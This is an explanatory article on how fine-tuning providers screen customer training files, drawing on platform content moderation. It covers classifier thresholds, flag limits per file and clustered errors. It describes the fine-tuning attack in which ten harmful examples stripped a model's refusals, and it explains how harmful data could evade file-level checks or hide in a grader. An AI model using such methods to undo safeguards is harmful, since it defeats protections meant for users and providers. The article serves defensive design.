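# What platform content moderation teaches about vetting customer fine-tuning data

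## How is a customer's training data vetted today, and why compare it with content moderation?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model on examples that a customer supplies. Businesses use it to make a general-purpose model write in a house style, sort documents into their own categories or produce output in a fixed format. Most send their examples to a provider, the company that runs the fine-tuning service, which adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and hosts the result. The provider therefore has to decide which files to train on. It may end up hosting a model that helps people do harm if it accepts a bad file, but being too strict means turning away paying customers who did nothing wrong.

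Social platforms have faced a similar decision for about two decades, every time a user uploads a post, picture or video. They sort uploads with automated classifiers, pass some to human reviewers, hear appeals and publish figures on their mistakes. Fine-tuning providers publish much less about their screening, so the platforms' record is an obvious place to look for guidance. But training files differ from posts in some ways that matter a great deal.

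### One job, from upload to use

The smallest file allowed in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company's guide for developers, has 10 examples. OpenAI recommends starting with 50.

A worked example from OpenAI uses a file of ten lines, the minimum. Each line pairs a question about the weather in an American city with the reply the customer wants, which is a structured request to a weather-lookup function that gives the city and asks for degrees Celsius. No line states a rule, and the model learns the pattern from repetition. After training, it should respond to a question about the weather somewhere else with the same kind of request.

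The customer uploads the file and gets back an identifier. The customer then creates a job, which is a request that names the file, the model to train and the training method. In this example, the model is GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. Training goes through the file's ten lines ten times, for a total of 1,700 tokens (fragments of words). About 15 minutes after the customer creates the job, the finished model is ready under its own name, and the customer can send it questions as with any other OpenAI model.

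Checks take place before and after training. A customer posted the log of a larger job on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. Validation of the uploaded files took seven seconds. Training started three seconds later and lasted about 47 minutes. The service then created the new model and began to evaluate its safety, but an internal error ended the job at that point. OpenAI's evaluation covers 13 categories of harm, and OpenAI withholds a model that does too badly in any of them.

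### Why providers check

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for working malware or instructions for a bomb. Fine-tuning changes the weights these refusals depend on, and a small amount of it can undo them. In 2023 researchers from Princeton, Stanford, Virginia Tech and IBM used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on 10 explicitly harmful examples at a cost of under $0.20. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by members of the team, reports that the resulting model complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including requests for malware and hate speech. The same method also worked on Llama-2-Chat, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download.

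The researchers had not trained either model on those tasks. They concluded that fine-tuning on the ten examples had broadly removed the safeguards and exposed bad behaviour the models already had, rather than teaching them new bad behaviour. That explains why so few examples were enough. A minimum file size offers no protection, since OpenAI's minimum is already ten examples.

Customers with no malicious intent can also make a model less safe. The same team fine-tuned models on popular, benign datasets and found that safety declined there too, though less. Later work still finds this effect but shows that it is harder to measure than it first appeared. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study of 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models, found that safety scores shifted, often substantially, with every factor it examined, including the random seed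 of the training run. A business that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about its products could therefore weaken the model's refusals unintentionally and then release it to its own users.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, and providers have since added defences. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, introduced extra evaluation steps for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. By October 2025, the defences listed in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) included filters on the training file, evaluations of the finished model and moderation of its output in use. Other methods change the training itself, for instance by mixing safety examples into the customer's data. The 2024 brief judged that no method then available was guaranteed to prevent harmful customization. One reason is that examples with no explicitly harmful content can also undo a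 model's safeguards, which is a problem for every filter on training data.

### What providers disclose about their checks

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* is the most detailed published account of how a provider vets customers' training data. Before training starts, an automatic check scans the data for four categories of harmful content (violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and fairness) and grades its severity. If any content exceeds a set severity level, the job fails and the customer gets a message that names the categories. Microsoft's sample message ends with "Please fix the data and try again." Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails this way.

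Customers cannot change the thresholds, and the check on training data ignores any custom content filter they have arranged with Microsoft. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025) described an organisation that had permission to modify its content filters but whose job still failed. ("RAI" stands for responsible AI.) The error message gave the harm type "violence" and the number 70, apparently a count of the flagged lines. Ayala wrote that those lines were essential to the classifier the organisation was building. The message also had a field for the numbers of sample lines, which makes it more helpful than Microsoft's published sample.

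Microsoft does not specify the severity level at which a job fails or whether one bad line is enough to fail it. Microsoft says the evaluation runs in a private workspace for that customer, in the same geography as the customer's other Azure resources, and that it keeps only the verdict on whether the model is deployable. This protects confidentiality but leaves less material for anyone who later wants to count the mistakes.

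OpenAI's guide describes at some length how the company tests the finished model, but not how it checks the uploaded file. Customers know the check exists because it has rejected their files. According to a refusal quoted in the forum thread *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, the moderation system blocked a file because "it contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or because the file was an attempt to create outputs that would violate them. "Too many" suggests that OpenAI tolerates some number or share of bad examples, but the message does not give the limit, identify the offending lines, or specify which of the two reasons applied. Another customer first ran a file through OpenAI's public moderation tool. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* reports that nearly every line passed, but the fine-tuning service still refused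 the file. The private check must therefore be stricter than the public tool, look for different things, or add up small risks across the file, but outsiders cannot tell which.

Amazon's check has a narrower stated purpose. Its Bedrock service hosts models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error that appears when automated tests flag a job for materials "potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's third-party license terms". AWS tells customers who get this error to make sure their dataset complies with Anthropic's usage policies, and to contact support if the error persists. AWS does not specify harm categories, a severity level or when in the job the tests run. A separate page, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, covers users' inputs and models' outputs, but not training files. It describes automated detection,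 human review in limited circumstances and the reporting of apparent child sexual abuse material to the authorities.

Google's guide to tuning its Gemini models covers size limits, regions and prices but doesn't mention any check of the examples for harmful content. Google does monitor use of its models by running automated classifiers to detect abuse, and it may log a customer's prompts when they raise suspicion. That monitoring doesn't show whether Google screens tuning data. The omission from the guide is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because OpenAI's guide omits a check that customers are known to encounter.

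Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, works differently. It lets customers fine-tune open-weight models, whose weights the developers have released to the public. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that Tinker gives customers basic operations to call from their own code, such as performing a training step or drawing a sample from the model. The customer's program can supply data as training proceeds, so there is no natural point at which to check a complete file.

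Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) gives the company the right to monitor customers' content, by automated or manual review, but expressly does not oblige it to do so. Customers are responsible for their data and must follow an acceptable use policy. The terms describe no screening before training. Customers may download certain open weights together with their own modifications, and the company cannot observe what a model does after it leaves the service. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) adds further conditions for the company's own models, which also apply to use through Tinker.

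### The market in December 2026

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that was attacked in the 2023 experiment. According to its published timeline, the company stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs on 7 May 2026 from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model with it. On 2 July it also stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027.

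Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tunes one of these in the first days of that month can use it for little more than a week, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer.

OpenAI told customers that it was shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because demand was falling. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company said that newer models follow instructions and formats so much better that prompts now do the same work more cheaply and quickly. The quoted passages do not mention safety.

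Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google still offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini, and Amazon of Claude. Microsoft has gone further and taken on some of the fine-tuning that OpenAI is giving up. In February, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on the Microsoft Foundry blog, announced that current customers could keep training both models for longer. Microsoft's *From fine-tuning to shared serving* describes a way, introduced in October, to serve several customized versions of a model from shared hardware. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) still included training in its summary of the platform's November updates.

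A check on example answers could miss a harmful aim in reinforcement fine-tuning, which Microsoft made generally available for GPT-5 in May, with restrictions on who may use it. The model produces its own answers during training and a grader scores them. The customer's file may contain no desired answers, and the harmful aim could be in the grader instead. In describing its data check, Microsoft names only GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

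### How a platform moderates content

On a large social platform, a moderation classifier scores each new upload for how likely it is to break a rule. If the score is above a high threshold, the platform immediately removes the item, limits its reach or puts a warning on it. Items with middling scores go into a queue for human reviewers, as do many of the items that other users report. The platform then notifies the person who posted the item, who can appeal and have a reviewer or another system look at the decision again. The platform also has reviewers label samples of what people viewed, to estimate how much violating material got through. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends parts of this process to companies that build apps on its models, advising them to settle who reviews reports, how urgent cases escalate and who can decide on action against a user. OpenAI's fine-tuning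 guide doesn't describe such a process for a blocked training file.

### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is acceptable material that a vetting system blocks, and a false negative is violating material that it lets through. Both terms can apply to a single training example or a whole fine-tuning job. The table below counts jobs, using invented numbers. A job is harmful if the resulting model would do what the provider's policy forbids, whether or not the customer intended it.

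| | System blocks the job | System passes the job | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful jobs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable jobs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all uploads that are violating before any screening, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of violating items that the system catches, 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of blocked items that are actually violating, 90 of 288, or about 31%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the system blocks, 198 of 9,900, or 2%.

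People often confuse precision with the false positive rate. This classifier blocks only one in fifty acceptable jobs, yet more than two thirds of the jobs it blocks are acceptable, because acceptable jobs outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. Precision falls further as harmful jobs become rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 jobs were harmful and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would catch 9 of them and block about 200 acceptable jobs, and precision would fall to roughly 4%.

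Precision therefore means little without a base rate, and the providers' accounts of their checks don't report precision, recall or the base rate. Part of the difficulty is that harmful training jobs are harder to tell from acceptable ones than harmful posts are. A reviewer can look at a removed post and decide whether the removal was right. But when a provider blocks a job before training, there is no model to examine, so the provider would have to train it anyway, under controlled conditions, to find out whether it would have been harmful.

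### The two settings side by side

Content moderation is a useful comparison because platforms and fine-tuning providers face a similar problem. Both receive more material than their staff could read, mostly from people with ordinary purposes, and both let a classifier make the first decision. Some of the people they refuse will change the upload and try again, and they can learn something from the refusal about what would be accepted. Platforms have worked under these conditions long enough to have tried several approaches and published the results.

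Content moderation and data vetting differ most in what they judge. A post can harm people through what they see in it, so a reviewer who understands the post has most of what they need to decide. A training file matters because of its effect on a model that does not exist yet. The provider reads the examples to predict that effect, and the prediction can be wrong even if the provider understands every example.

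Providers also lack reports from the public. Platforms learn about many of the posts they missed because somebody sees them and complains. Outside the provider, usually only the customer sees a training file. People who use the finished model may notice bad answers, but they can't see the training data, and a malicious customer may be the only user.

Fine-tuning providers receive far fewer submissions than large platforms do, but each submission can be very large. OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models since then. If 300,000 jobs arrived evenly over a year, that would make about 820 a day. According to the Microsoft post from February 2026, hundreds of customers use fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. At that scale, people could look at least briefly into every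 job that a classifier flags. Reading the files in full would be much harder, because a single Gemini tuning file can hold up to 10 million text examples.

Those files may also contain material the customer has good reason to keep private, such as support conversations, internal documents or code. In *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, Microsoft promises not to use uploaded training data to improve any other model, and reserves the fine-tuned model for the customer who made it. Thinking Machines Lab treats confidential datasets as the customer's confidential information and limits access to staff and contractors who need it, but keeps the right to review data manually. Such terms allow human review, but the reviewer may see private material, which is not a concern when a platform's moderator opens a public post.

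Finally, fine-tuning customers pay, so a provider that wrongly blocks one loses revenue and perhaps the account. This gives the provider a commercial reason to care about false positives, but also to let doubtful jobs through. Contracts differ on who pays when something goes wrong. Microsoft waives the charge for a job that fails its data check. Thinking Machines Lab refunds fees only where the law requires it, and customers it suspends still owe any charges that accrue during the suspension.

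| | Social platform | Fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|
| What the company judges | A post, picture or video, by its content and context | A file of examples, as a proxy for the model that it will produce |
| Who can see the material | Often the public, or at least the recipients | The customer and, within limits, the provider |
| Who reports problems | Users, outside organisations, the platform's own systems | Mostly the provider's own systems; users of the model see its answers but not the data |
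| Volume | Millions of uploads a day or more on the largest platforms, each usually small | Hundreds of thousands of models in the early period of OpenAI's service; up to 10 million text examples in one file at Google |
| Confidentiality | Low for public posts, higher for private messages | High: files can hold business secrets and personal data |
| Whether the customer pays | Usually not; advertising pays for most services | Yes; Microsoft waives the charge when its data check fails a job, while Thinking Machines Lab generally gives no refunds |

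## How should a classifier's scores decide whether a file is accepted?

A provider that runs a moderation classifier over a training file gets several scores for each example, and must turn thousands of scores into one decision about whether to accept the file. Much of what platforms have learned about setting thresholds for single items applies here, but combining results across a file raises new problems.

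### From text to scores

A moderation classifier is usually a language model retrained to sort text rather than continue it. It gives a passage one score for each category of harm. OpenAI offers such a model free to developers, with 13 categories that include harassment, hate, self-harm, violence and advice on committing crimes. The model's scores range from 0 to 1, and it also returns a yes-or-no verdict for each category and one overall flag. A still from a war film, for instance, gets a violence score above 0.8.

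OpenAI describes the score as the model's confidence, which is not the same as a probability. Among passages that score 0.8, the share that break the rule may be well above or below 80%, and a provider can find out only by having people label a sample. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. It also plans to keep upgrading the model, so cut-offs may need recalibrating. Otherwise, a provider could refuse a file in June that it accepted in March, although neither the file nor the rule had changed.

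The scores are also better in some categories than in others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category. The curve shows the classifier's precision and recall at different thresholds, and a perfect classifier has an area of 1. OpenAI's model reaches 0.950 for sexual content and 0.875 for violence, but 0.747 for illicit advice, 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment.

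Rare categories tend to score lower on this measure even when a classifier separates them equally well, so the test data may explain part of the gap. The tests date from September 2024. Still, a provider cannot assume that a threshold of 0.8 produces the same error rates in every category. Instructions for doing harm, the category a fine-tuning provider has most reason to worry about, are among those with weaker results.

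### Thresholds and severity

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a platform knows the probability *p* that a post breaks a rule. Leaving up a violating post does harm *M*, and removing an acceptable one does harm *B*. Removing the post does less harm on average when *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which simplifies to *p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*). If missing a credible threat is 99 times as bad as removing a harmless joke, the platform should remove a post when the probability that it is a threat exceeds 1%. If removing a legitimate political post is nine times as bad as leaving up an insult, the platform should remove a post only when the probability that it is an insult exceeds 90%.

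Nobody knows exactly how large these harms are, but the formula explains why platforms sort violations into severity tiers with separate thresholds, and why they use milder actions at lower scores. Adding a warning label or queuing a post for review harms an innocent user less than removing the post, so *B* is smaller and the platform can act on weaker evidence.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed its tiers in January 2025. Its filters had scanned for any policy violation, but chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that they would now focus on illegal and high-severity violations, and that Meta would act on lesser ones only after someone reported them. The filters would also "require much higher confidence before taking down content", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

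According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half, while the prevalence of violating content stayed largely unchanged for most problem areas. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content that quarter, the lowest figure since 2018, and that spam removals dropped from 730 million to 366 million.

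SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, objected that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations. The arithmetic is sound, because a platform that halves its removals and changes nothing else will also halve its wrongful removals without making any single decision more reliable. Meta's spam removals did fall by half, but that figure is worldwide, and its count of mistakes covers only the United States.

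The prevalence figures are better evidence that the higher thresholds did little damage, but they have become harder to interpret. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the precision of removals on Facebook above 90%, but also reported that prevalence had risen for nudity and graphic violence on both platforms and for bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed the increases largely to changes in how it trains reviewers, which affect how they label the samples. Meta had also relaxed its rules on hate speech in January, so its figures do not isolate the effect of the thresholds.

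A fine-tuning provider can copy only half of this change. It can require more confidence before it blocks a file for crude language or mild insults, but it can't rely on people to report what gets through, because hardly anyone apart from the customer will ever see the file. If the provider stops checking the data for something, it has to check for it in the finished model or in how the model is used.

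### Matching known illegal material

Some material can be rejected without choosing a score threshold. Platforms look for known images of child sexual abuse by computing a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each upload and comparing it with the hashes of images that people have already verified. An image still matches after small changes such as resizing or compression. OpenAI directs developers to hash lists kept by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. One match is enough to stop an upload, regardless of the file's size or its other contents.

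A match is strong evidence, but its reliability depends on how the list was compiled and how accurate the matching tool is. *Beyond Accuracy*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, reports that some organisations add an image to their list on one person's decision, while others require three people to agree. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no published method behind the claim that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's matching tool, makes at most one false match in 50 billion. Their own tests cast serious doubt on that figure. A trained reviewer should therefore confirm a match before the provider accuses a customer.

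Matching cannot find new abuse images, so companies add a classifier. OpenAI matches uploads against material flagged by its own child safety team or held in a library from Thorn, a child-protection organisation. It also runs a Thorn classifier to look for abuse images that nobody has catalogued. Thorn markets its classifiers for screening training data too, including a text classifier for examples that could lead a model to break the rules. OpenAI tells developers never to send known or suspected abuse images to its general-purpose moderation model.

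### Precision in tests and in live use

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its new classifier of child abuse images. A model card sets out a model's training, test results and limits. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes it as the first for a classifier of this kind. ROOST, which develops open-source safety tools, highlights OpenAI's explanation of why a classifier's precision on real traffic can differ greatly from its precision on a test set.

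Much of the difference between a classifier's precision in testing and in live use can come from the base rate, which may be far higher in the test set. For example, a hypothetical classifier might catch 90% of abusive images and wrongly flag 1% of others. Its precision would be about 99% on a test set where half the images are abusive, but below 1% in live use if only one image in 10,000 is abusive.

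*OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool and find about as many abusive ones. An image flagged by the new classifier would therefore be about twice as likely to contain abuse as one flagged by the existing tool. The comparison is useful because the base rate of abusive images is the same for both tools.

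Early partners' results show how much the setting matters. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The two figures measure different things, since fal counted only high-confidence flags and a confirmed flag doesn't always lead to a ban. Neither company could have calculated its figure from a test set.

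A provider screening training files faces the same difficulty, and it has to work out precision for whole files rather than single examples.

### From examples to files

Suppose a hypothetical classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless examples, and its errors are independent. A clean file of 1,000 examples then has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of getting no flags. A rule that refused any flagged file would therefore turn away about 63% of innocent customers with files of this size.

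The provider can do much better by counting the flags in each file. When errors are rare and independent, the number of flags in a clean file follows a Poisson distribution, so the average is enough to calculate the chance of each count. Here the average is one flag per file. About 37% of clean files have no flags, 37% have one, 18% have two, 6% have three and 1.5% have four. A rule that blocks files with five or more flags would therefore stop only about 0.4% of clean files.

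Now suppose ten of the 1,000 examples are harmful and the classifier has a recall of 80%. On average it flags eight of the ten and one harmless example. The file is accepted only if the classifier flags fewer than five examples in total, which requires it to miss at least six of the harmful ones. The five-flag rule catches more than 99% of such files, but only about 64% of files with five harmful examples.

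How well a flag limit works depends heavily on the size of the file. A clean file of 100,000 examples gets about 100 flags by chance, so the five-flag rule would block every file that size. The provider has to raise the limit, but then it can't reliably detect ten harmful examples, because they add only about eight flags to a count that has a standard deviation of ten across clean files. In the table below, the limit for each size is set so that about 0.4% of clean files reach it.

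| Examples in the file | Average flags in a clean file | Flags needed to block | Files with ten harmful examples that the rule catches |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | more than 99% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | about 32% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 128 | about 3% |

The rule would catch 90% of the largest files only if each contained about 50 harmful examples. How much that matters is uncertain. Ten harmful examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards in 2023, but those ten were the whole file. The experiment does not show that ten mixed with 100,000 harmless examples would have had the same effect.

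A second check on the flagged examples helps more than any adjustment to the limit. The first classifier may have to be fast to read 100,000 examples, but the provider can run a slower, more accurate model on the 108 or so that it flags. Suppose this second model clears 95% of the wrongly flagged examples and confirms 95% of the harmful ones. A clean file then keeps five flags on average, and a file with ten harmful examples keeps between 12 and 13. Blocking files with 13 or more flags would catch about half of those harmful files instead of 3%, and would stop about 0.2% of clean ones. This assumes that the second model doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, which is optimistic if both were trained on similar data.

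The 0.1% error rate is also optimistic. In *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested moderation models on 1,500 labelled examples from a live safety system. Their main model assigned a risk category to between 5.2% and 7.1% of the 566 benign examples, depending on the set-up. The mix of examples doesn't mirror live traffic, and ordinary business data might produce far fewer errors. But at 5.2%, a clean file of 1,000 examples would get 52 flags on average, with a standard deviation of seven. Ten harmful examples would add between seven and eight flags, making them about as hard to detect as in the table's largest file.

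### How many blocked files are innocent

As before, each file has 1,000 examples and the error rate is 0.1%. If one job in 1,000 is harmful, then 100 of 100,000 jobs are harmful, and the five-flag rule catches nearly all of them. It also blocks about 366 of the 99,900 clean files, so roughly four in five blocked files are clean.

A file blocked for exceeding the flag limit is about 200 times as likely to be harmful as a file picked at random, which is a good reason to look at it more closely. But the flag count alone is weak grounds for telling a customer that their data breaks the rules, since that message would be wrong about 80% of the time.

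Raising the limit by one flag, to six, cuts the number of clean files blocked to about 59 and still catches 98 or 99 of the 100 harmful ones. The share of blocked files that are clean falls from nearly 80% to under 40%. A provider that doesn't know its error rates could easily choose the worse of the two limits. These figures are also fragile because they depend on errors being independent.

### Errors that cluster

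A classifier's mistakes depend on the kind of text it scores. If it wrongly flags one counselling transcript, it will probably flag others like it, and a clinic's training file may contain only such transcripts.

Suppose 1% of customers work on subjects where the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless examples, and the rate for everyone else is about 0.08%. The average over all customers is still 0.1%, so a provider that looked only at the average would notice no change. But a clean file of 1,000 examples from one of the affected customers now gets about 20 flags, and the five-flag rule almost always blocks it. Across all customers, the rule blocks about 1.15% of clean files, three times as many as before, and nearly nine in ten of those files come from the affected 1%. With the same base rate as before, about 92% of blocked files are clean, and raising the limit to six barely helps.

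Clustered errors fall repeatedly on the same customers, so a clinic whose transcripts are wrongly rejected cannot solve the problem by sending different ones. If errors were independent, they would be spread across customers, and a customer who had one file wrongly rejected could expect the next to be accepted.

Missed examples also cluster. If ten harmful examples share a style that the classifier doesn't recognise, it may miss all ten. In the extreme case where it flags either all of them or none, the chance of catching the file is about 80%, the same as the recall for a single example, rather than the 99% calculated by assuming independence. That assumption therefore understates both of the five-flag rule's error rates.

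OpenAI's category definitions suggest which customers would be harmed if a file were refused because of its category. The category for self-harm intent covers text in which a speaker talks of harming themselves, as callers to a crisis line do. The violence category covers depictions of death or injury, which are common in a criminal lawyer's case summaries. A safety team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests needs examples of those requests, and OpenAI warns that even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content. In cases like these, the classifier may have applied its definition correctly, and the mistake is to treat the category as a reason to refuse the file. This may have happened to the Azure customer whose job failed over 70 violent lines.

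A classifier can also make more errors on some dialects than on others. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. The classifiers learned this bias from the human labels in those datasets. A customer whose training data comes from speakers of such a dialect, for example a support service that transcribes its calls, could get far more false flags than a similar business.

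Those classifiers are now old, and there is less evidence on current ones. OpenAI acknowledged in June 2026 that its moderation models may be biased in how they treat some demographic attributes. To reduce this bias, its researchers wrote template sentences with the subject left blank. A sentence calling its subject selfish, for example, is hateful if the subject is a demographic group and safe if it is an object such as a blanket. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier version raised its average area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. OpenAI says the bias is mitigated to some degree but gives no error rates by dialect.

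*OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) highlights the clearest recent measurement, an image classifier's results by race. The classifier caught about 61% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 85% to 90% for the other groups reported. This gap is in missed violations rather than false flags, so a provider can't use it to judge how a current text classifier handles dialect. But it shows that a new model can still have a large gap that an overall figure hides. To find such gaps in its own screening, a provider has to measure errors separately for each kind of customer.

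### Depicting, discussing and enabling harm

A novel that depicts a poisoning, a toxicologist's report that discusses one, and a recipe for the poison that enables one may all use the same words. The recipe is usually the most serious for a provider, because a model trained to answer requests with recipes will probably supply more of them.

Only some of OpenAI's moderation categories separate depicting harm from encouraging it or explaining how to do it. The illicit category covers only content that gives advice or instructions, but the general self-harm category covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. Newer classifiers let the provider write its own definitions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy with each input, so a provider could write one that accepts war fiction but rejects bomb-making instructions. The model may not follow that policy, however.

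*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested this with three written criteria: whether the surface wording was offensive, whether the author meant harm, and whether the text itself contained usable methods or details. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two older open-weight models judged the same texts from four public moderation datasets, applying one criterion at a time.

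The datasets had only one combined label per text, so the study needed separate labels for wording, intent and usable detail. GPT-4.1, without being told these criteria, scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as offensive vocabulary, approval of harm and procedural detail. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into a safe or unsafe label for each criterion. On a sample of 200 texts, these labels matched the majority view of five human annotators in 82% of cases for wording, 84% for intent and 98% for usable detail. The labels are approximations, especially for intent, where pairs of annotators agreed only 71% of the time.

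The models often flagged mild, joking or quoted language because of its wording, even though the criterion excluded it. On a set of public online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the texts with unsafe wording but only 33% of those with harmful intent. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91% and 25%, respectively.

The models also confused intent with enabling. A question about how to kill someone and get away with it shows harmful intent but contains no method, yet Llama 3.1, one of the open-weight models, marked it unsafe on both criteria. It also flagged a question about which piracy sites to avoid as enabling piracy. From a set of real chatbot conversations, Zhang and colleagues selected the texts that require different answers on the two criteria. GPT-5.2 got both answers right for 17% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 7%, although both models were about 90% accurate on the same dataset's ordinary combined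 labels.

Both models are well behind the current frontier, and newer ones may do better. The result still suggests a test that a provider can run before relying on a written policy, which is to give the model examples that one criterion should allow and another should forbid, and check whether its answer changes. High accuracy on a standard benchmark doesn't show that a model applies the written criteria, because it can score well using a single general impression of how harmful a text is.

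Training data makes the distinction easier to apply in one respect, since each example usually separates the prompt from the desired answer. An example with a dangerous question teaches the model to refuse if the answer is a refusal, and to comply if the answer gives instructions. The provider should therefore score the answer separately, with the prompt as context. If it scores the pair as a whole, a safety team's file and an attacker's file can get similar scores.

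### What a file-level rule should contain

A good rule sets a separate limit for each category. The limit should be one for verified matches with illegal images, low for answers that enable serious harm, and much higher for depictions or discussion of it. Separate limits also make small clusters of harmful examples easier to detect. Suppose the 100 chance flags in a file of 100,000 fall evenly into ten categories, and ten harmful examples all belong to one of them. A limit of 23 flags in any category would catch about 10% of such files, compared with 3% for a single limit on the total, and would block slightly fewer clean files.

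The categories have to be broad enough for the classifier to tell apart. Sun and Zhang's model chose the right one of 16 top-level categories in about 80% of cases, and got every finer subdivision right as well in 47%. Giving it ten relevant lessons from past decisions raised these figures to 90% and 82%, so a provider that keeps good records of its decisions can eventually use finer categories. The lessons also raised the share of benign examples flagged from 6.4% to 7.1%.

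The limits also have to grow with the file, but more slowly. If the provider turned five flags per 1,000 examples into a fixed share of 0.5%, a file of 100,000 could collect 500 flags before the rule blocked it. About 100 would come from chance, so a customer could include nearly 500 harmful examples and still have an even chance of getting through. A better method is to multiply the file's size by the measured false positive rate and add a margin for chance variation. In a large file, a margin of about 2.7 times the square root of the expected number of flags stops roughly 0.4% of clean files. For small files, the provider should calculate the limit exactly, as in the table. The provider should measure the false positive rate on accepted files on similar subjects, so that it compares a clinic's file with files from other clinics.

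Files that score between the thresholds for acceptance and refusal should go to human review. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes a similar division of labour, in which people still make the most complex and consequential decisions as the company hands more enforcement to AI. In the illustration, a provider could accept files of 1,000 examples with up to four flags, review those with five to nine, and refuse those with ten or more. Hardly any clean files would reach ten flags by chance. The provider would refuse about 37% of the files with ten harmful examples and review nearly all the rest. At 820 jobs a day, the rough figure for OpenAI's early service, it would also review about three clean files a day.

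This version of the rule would fail when errors cluster, because a clinic's 20 flags would get its file refused outright. The upper limit should therefore count only answers that appear to enable serious harm. Files with many flags for depiction or discussion should go to review, no matter how high the count, so that a reviewer can consider what the customer does and what the model is for.

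## Why can harmless-looking examples produce a harmful model?

A training example affects a model only through what the model learns from the whole file, and the model can learn something that no single example contains. A rule that counts flagged examples can miss this because it assumes that the harm is in individual examples, as it mostly is in individual posts on a platform.

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the desired answers in the training file more probable. It does this by minimising the average of −log *p*(answer | prompt) over the file's examples. That average doesn't depend on how the model responds to prompts outside the file, but the same weights produce those responses, so training on one subject can change the model's behaviour on others.

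### Ordinary data that weakens refusals

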